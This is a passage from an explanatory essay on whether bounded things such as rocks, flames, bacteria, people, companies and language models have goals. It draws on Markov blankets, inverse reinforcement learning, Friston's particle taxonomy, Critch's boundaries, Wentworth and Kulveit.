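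People also want some boundaries to be crossed, as in surgery. Davidad thinks we would need "boundary protocols", rules for when a boundary may open, but doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics. Cells pose a similar problem because they let in some viruses as well as nutrients. Critch's decision rules may help to tell these apart, because a cell's usual rule predicts its next actions poorly once a virus has taken over, but not when nutrients have entered.

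For the parent, a goal about boundaries would be that nobody injures the child, locks the child up or breaks into the child's home. A neighbour could check most of this without knowing what the parent means by "safe". But few parents would consider this goal enough, because it would be met even if the child was hungry, lonely or seriously ill.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour at the boundary

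Can we find out which of these goals an agent has by watching it? One proposal is to locate the agent's boundary, record its inputs and outputs, and look for the reward function that best explains them. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In one version, we choose the reward function R that maximises

P(actions | internal states, R) × P(R)

The first factor is how probable the agent's actions would be if it were pursuing R. The second is how plausible R was before we saw any behaviour, and it usually favours simple functions.

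Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, though some of the differences between them are harmless. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the agent's choices, and neither does doubling every reward if the agent always picks the best action.

A more serious problem is that behaviour reveals nothing about things the agent can't affect. Suppose the parent's utility is the child's safety (1 if safe, 0 if not) plus w times the happiness of a stranger. For each action a, the expected utility is

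P(safe | a) + w × (expected happiness of the stranger)

If nothing the parent does affects the stranger, the second term is the same for every action, so the parent behaves identically whether w is 0, 100 or −100. Wentworth uses this kind of case to show that even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour leaves its values badly underdetermined. A questionnaire might help, but only if the parent answers honestly.

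A goal about the world is also hard to distinguish from a goal about one's own estimate of it. If the parent pays for the safer flat, the child is safe with probability 0.95. There is then a 0.95 chance that an accurate phone call will leave the parent certain that the child is safe, and a 0.05 chance that it will leave the parent certain that the child isn't, so the parent's average confidence after the call is also 0.95. If the parent instead rigs the phone and remembers doing so, its messages carry no information, and the probability that the child is safe and the parent's average confidence both stay at 0.80. So a parent who wants the child to be safe and a parent who wants to feel confident that the child is safe will make the same choice. This holds for any agent that reasons perfectly and remembers what it has done.

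To tell whether a parent cares about the child or only about feeling confident, we would have to offer an unusual choice, such as a pill that makes the parent certain that all is well and forget having taken it. A parent who cares only about feeling confident would take it, while one who cares about the child would refuse if taking it meant doing less to help. The rigged phone is a similar test for goals about messages. But an observer who only watches ordinary behaviour will rarely see such a choice.

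The formula can even determine in advance what the agent's goals can be about. If R depends only on the agent's internal states and actions, the child's safety isn't among the possible goals, however the parent behaves. Preferring simple functions can have a similar effect, because "good news arrives" is easier to define from what happens at the boundary than "the child is safe". We could let R depend on outside variables, but we would have to choose which ones, and our model might not include the one the parent cares about.

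## Which bounded things have goals

A rock has no goals, but theories that define agents by their boundaries have difficulty excluding it. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock organises itself, has a fairly clear edge, and usually keeps that edge for longer than any living thing does. If a good boundary were enough for agency, a boulder would be more of an agent than a mouse.

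The replies all add some further condition to the boundary.

### Things that infer their own actions

In their work on path integrals, Friston and colleagues call anything with the four-part pattern of states a "particle", whatever its size. They distinguish several kinds:

- An *inert* particle has no active states, so the outside affects it but it doesn't affect the outside. Their example is the interior of a black hole.
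- An *active* particle has active states.
- A *conservative* particle moves without random fluctuations. Arguably all large things belong here, because the fluctuations of their many parts average out.
- A *strange* particle is an active one whose active states do not directly influence its internal states.

In the usual pattern, active states may directly influence internal states. In a strange particle they don't, so the internal states can register what the particle is doing only through its senses. For example, a person in a dark room knows where their arm is through receptors in the muscles and joints. We can then interpret the internal states as encoding beliefs about the particle's own actions as well as about the outside. Friston and colleagues think this makes strange particles appear to have agency, and they count people as strange particles. They describe a thermostat as sentient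 only in a weak sense, and a bacterium's swimming toward food as reflexive.

A boulder that has been in the sun all day warms the air after dark. The heat comes from inside and passes through the surface, so the rock affects the outside and is inert only if we leave heat out of the description. Its surface temperature isn't a proper active state, though, because the air influences it directly.

Strangeness is a better criterion for excluding the rock, but some very simple machines also meet it. A heating controller is strange if it gets its valve's position only from a sensor on the valve, because the valve then has no direct effect on the controller's memory. A person is strange for the same reason. If an engineer added a wire that fed the valve's position straight into the controller's memory, the controller would stop being strange, though it might heat the room exactly as before. Since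 strangeness can change without affecting what a thing does, it is unlikely to be what distinguishes things that have goals from things that don't.

The classification also doesn't specify what a thing's goals are. Friston and colleagues explain elsewhere that simulating a particular creature requires a generative model (a model of how sensory signals arise) suited to it. That model includes the creature's preferences, so whoever writes the model has to specify them.

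### How much crosses the border, and what happens after damage

*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* suggests that rocks are too independent of their surroundings to be agents. We could therefore define agents as things that exchange a limited amount of information with their surroundings, with a lower limit that would exclude rocks and an upper limit that would exclude pure noise.

The two-bit agent from the discussion of causal blankets shows why this doesn't work. It exchanges about 1 bit per step with its lamp, but it isn't pursuing anything, because it sets its switch at random and never uses its record of the lamp. Suppose somebody builds a similar device to keep the lamp lit, and it always holds the switch on. It takes in about 0.47 bits per step but sends out none, because a switch that never moves carries no information. This device has a purpose, yet it exchanges less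 than half as much information as the first. The post itself criticizes the proposal for ignoring how people act as parts of families, companies and countries.

One commenter on the post denies that a rock's boundary is especially robust. Smashing a rock with a hammer destroys it, but a person hit with a hammer is injured and still exists, because people act on the world to keep their internal states within a certain range.

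This reply points to a real difference, but recovery is common in things without goals. A candle flame springs back after a light puff of air, and a soap bubble becomes round again after a gentle poke. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) suggests a stricter standard. It borrows a definition, attributed to William James, of intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means.

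Their clearest example is the newt's kidney. A cross-section of one of its tubules normally shows eight to ten cells around a channel. Experimenters can make the cells larger by giving them extra copies of their genome, and fewer cells then build a tubule of the same size. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself and leaves the channel in the middle, so the newt gets the same tubule through a different mechanism.

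Flatworms do something similar. Their heads quickly disintegrate in water containing barium, but the worms then grow new heads that work despite it, with only a handful of genes changing their activity. A flame has no such alternative and goes out if the wick is too wet to burn.

Reaching the same outcome by different means is better evidence of a goal than recovering from a disturbance, but the goal need not concern the thing's own boundary. A chess program can reach checkmate by many routes, but it does nothing to protect the computer it runs on. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room warm in varying weather but doesn't repair itself if it is broken.

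### Why self-maintaining things are common

The best argument connecting boundaries with goals is Critch's point that things whose decisions help preserve them last longer and so become common. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* calls this the "survival of the survivalists".

Suppose 100 things of each of two kinds form every year. The first kind do not repair their boundaries, and 10% of them fall apart each year, while the second kind do, and only 1% fall apart. Each population grows until losses equal arrivals, at 1,000 for the first kind and 10,000 for the second. A thing picked at random from both populations would then probably be one that maintains itself, although both kinds form equally often.

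If 100 rocks form each year and one in a million crumbles each year, there will eventually be about 100 million of them. The argument from persistence explains why durable things are common, whatever makes them durable. It applies to decisions only when a thing, such as a cell, is too delicate to last without upkeep.

Reproduction complicates this. If one kind of animal has a 10% chance of dying each year and leaves one surviving offspring every ten years on average, its numbers stay level. If another kind always dies within the year but leaves two surviving offspring, its numbers double annually, so one animal becomes 1,024 after ten years. The second kind becomes far more common, even though each animal maintains its boundary for a much shorter time. A defender could say that the lineage is what persists, but a lineage consists of animals scattered over a continent, and its boundary is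 hard to define.

The argument also doesn't explain goals beyond maintaining the boundary. Two people might eat, sleep and avoid danger equally well, while one collects stamps and the other writes poetry. Their boundaries last equally long, so the survival argument can't explain why their interests differ. Critch doesn't claim that it can. *Part 3a* mentions that organisms have other, idiosyncratic goals, and says that living systems are often not very agentic even when they have preferences.

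Those other goals could still grow out of maintenance. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, described how this might happen in another AXRP interview with Filan, *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. An active inference system with no built-in preferences would explore a little and then mostly try to make its surroundings predictable. Kulveit guesses that evolution had already equipped simple animals with controls for things like body temperature, and later connected a general-purpose predictor to them. The animal can't revise its expectation of being at the right temperature, so it has to act to make that expectation true.

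The predictor then learns other expectations that help fulfil the fixed ones. Someone who has often been out in 10 °C weather learns to expect to wear a sweater when it is that cold, and this expectation leads them to pick one up on the way out. Kulveit thinks people want different things largely because they learned from different experiences, and because language and culture give them more things to predict.

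If this is right, the process starts with maintenance, but most of what a person ends up wanting comes from their history, so two people with equally good boundaries can have quite different goals.

### Known boundaries, unknown goals

We learn little about a thing's goals from knowing where its boundary is, even when the thing is a very simple organism. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth discusses how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. It is so small that its measurements of the sugar around it are very noisy, so it has to track the concentration over time. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Chemical tags on its receptors help it compare present and past. When the concentration stays high, the tags return to their usual number, so they register changes in concentration.

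Biologists say that *E. coli* gathers information, keeps an internal model and makes decisions to achieve its goals. But their detailed models are equations for chemical reactions, with some feedback loops. Wentworth says there is no good way to derive the goals from the equations. This difficulty remains even though everyone agrees that the bacterium ends at its outer membrane and biologists know a lot about what passes through it.

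Financial markets pose the opposite problem, because we know what they do but can't find a single set of preferences behind it. Wentworth found an existing result that even ideal markets don't have a utility function. This is surprising because it is very hard to extract free money from a large market, and according to the coherence theorems of decision theory, a trader from whom nobody can extract free money must act as if maximising expected utility.

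A small example shows why. Suppose a market has two traders. The first always keeps two-thirds of their wealth in Apple shares and the rest in Google shares, and the second does the reverse. Together they hold 150 shares of each company. If they are equally rich, half of all the wealth is in each company, and one Apple share trades for one Google share. If the first trader has four-fifths of the wealth, the fraction of all wealth in Apple is

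(4/5 × 2/3) + (1/5 × 1/3) = 3/5,

and one Apple share trades for 1.5 Google shares. The market as a whole holds the same shares in both cases but accepts different trades, so no utility function over its total holdings can describe it. What it accepts depends on who became rich along the way.

Wentworth concludes that the theorems need revising, because they assume that preferences don't depend on how a system reached its present state. Markets also show that a group can be hard to exploit, as a good agent would be, without having the kind of goal the theorems attribute to agents.

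Wentworth compares real systems with an ideal agent, and expects people to be closer to the ideal than bacteria, and both to be much closer than rocks. Pezzulo and Levin also treat this as a matter of degree, and compare systems by how far the largest goals they can pursue extend in space and time. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, whereas a person can work to stabilise food prices for the next century, though their own boundary will be gone long before it ends. By this measure, a system's goals can extend far beyond its boundary.

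### When several agents count as one

Blankets nest, so a group of agents can have one too, and under the conditions de Vries gives, the group fits the equations for a single agent. But whether a group forms a statistical unit and whether it has goals are separate questions, as we saw with the identical solar panels that an algorithm counted as one agent.

Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency: A Missing Piece in AI Alignment*, written as a dialogue with the AI system Claude, starts from goals instead. Kulveit counts a group as an agent if it is useful to describe the group as having beliefs and desires, and is most interested in cases where it is useful to describe the members this way too, such as a company and its employees. Kulveit admits to having no satisfactory answer yet to what distinguishes a real "superagent" from agents that merely happen to be together.

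Part of the difficulty is that existing mathematics describes groups and their members in different terms. Voting theory starts with people who have preferences, but it produces a decision or a contract rather than another agent with its own preferences. Kulveit wants a theory in which groups and members are the same kind of object and each can have goals about the other, so that it could express "the company wants its employees to be more loyal". Cartesian frames can't express this because they don't include goals. In market models, the whole and its parts influence each other, but only through trades.

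Kulveit gave Filan the example of a cult, whose members lose some of their agency to the group. In a good family, belonging helps the members get what they want. The difference is hard to capture with utility functions, because the cult's members now want what the cult wants.

A group's boundary doesn't show whose goals its members serve, and may even be misleading. A cult that bans newspapers and telephone calls lets in much less information than a family does, so it has a tighter boundary. That might make the cult easier to describe as one agent, whether its members serve their own goals or someone else's.

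A reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue proposes a test for whether a group has a shared intention. A choice counts as intentional if, for some beliefs and some utility function, it is better than every alternative. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a coin. One player believes that the other will foresee any definite choice and beat it. Given that belief, a definite choice wins with probability 0 and flipping wins with probability 1/2, so flipping is intentional. Flipping can be intentional for the other player for the same reason.

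If we treat the pair as a single agent and both players flip, the four outcomes are equally likely, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the four utilities. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so some definite pair of choices is always at least as good as flipping. The pair therefore doesn't act intentionally, even though each player does. If both players choose heads instead, the pair passes the test, since it might want two heads.

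The reviewer calls this model extremely simplistic, and its test is too permissive, since two strangers in different cities who both happen to choose heads also pass it. As with the intentional stance, it is too easy to invent a goal that fits what somebody has already done.

Cells give a more convincing case of a shared goal. Pezzulo and Levin describe how cells that share electrical signals can jointly store a target far larger than any one cell could represent, such as the shape of a limb. When an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses a leg, its cells rebuild the leg. Each cell's own goals concern its chemistry over micrometres and minutes. We have reason to attribute the larger goal to the group because we can disturb the limb, watch the group restore it, and check that no single cell represented the limb's shape.

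The same test could be useful for companies. If a firm replaces a sales team that has left, that may be only because a manager wanted a new one. A better sign of a company-wide goal would be departments restoring something, such as the firm's market share, that nobody in the firm was trying to restore.

### Seven cases compared

The table applies the main criteria to seven cases. The last column shows whether describing the thing as having goals helps to predict it. An asterisk marks an inference about a case that the criterion's supporters don't settle.

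| | Clear border | Kind of particle | Exchange within limits | Repairs itself | Goals help to predict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | Inert, if we ignore heat* | No, too little | No | No |
| Flame | Disputed | Active* | Unclear* | Yes, if the damage is slight* | No* |
| Thermostat | Yes* | Active | Yes* | No* | Borderline |
| Bacterium | Yes* | Active | Yes* | Yes* | Yes |
| Human | Yes* | Strange | Yes | Yes | Yes |
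| Company | Unclear* | Strange* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes |
| Language model on several machines | Unclear* | Strange* | Yes* | No* | Yes* |

No other column matches the last one. Repairing itself comes fairly close, but it includes the flame and leaves out the language model.

The company counts as strange because its head office learns what its salespeople have done only through reports and sales figures. The language model counts as strange for a similar reason. It produces probabilities for the next word, a separate step uses them to pick a word at random, and that word reaches the model only when it is fed back as input. If strangeness gave people their agency, every text generator of this type would have agency too, including a tiny one that produces nonsense.

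A language model's border is unclear because engineers can put each half of the model on a different machine. The halves communicate only through a cable, so a record of its traffic could make a very good boundary around either half, but neither half can write an answer without the other. The same machines may also be working on unrelated tasks for thousands of people. If there is a goal, such as fixing a fault in somebody's program, it belongs to one of these tasks. When a machine fails, software written by the operators moves the work elsewhere, so the model doesn't repair itself.

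Kulveit told Filan in 2024 that language models lacked the fast loop between action and perception that people have. When you move your hand, you see the change at once, whereas a chatbot's answers affect what it later learns slowly, if at all. This no longer applies to a model that runs a program, reads the error message a second later and tries again, because it has such a loop within the task even if its weights stay the same.

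### Neither necessary nor sufficient

The rock shows that a boundary is not sufficient for having goals. Whether one is necessary depends on what we mean by a boundary.

A thing can have goals without having an exact Markov blanket. People have goals, even though their memories probably prevent the present state of their skin and senses from being an exact Markov blanket.

To say that a thing has a goal, we seem to need some way to tell what it does from what happens to it. We can't say that a person is trying to cross a river unless we can distinguish swimming from drifting. A rough division into inputs and outputs is enough for this. The division can follow one task across many machines, and the thing with the goal doesn't have to build or maintain it.

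Enactivists would object that a thing that doesn't maintain itself has no goals of its own, because nothing matters to it. This is a good reason to treat a thermostat differently from a bacterium. But López-Díaz and Gershenson, who share much of this view, treat goals that come from within as one sign among several, and say in *A Matter of Time* that this sign alone doesn't separate every organism from every possible machine.

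A boundary is more useful for deciding whose goal something is. If we draw it around the thermostat alone, the target of 20 °C comes from outside, through the dial. If we also include the person who set the dial, the target comes from inside. The room gets equally warm either way, so the choice of boundary depends on what we want to explain. The thermostat is enough to explain why the heating came on at six, but to explain why the target is 20 °C and not 17 °C, we have to include the person.
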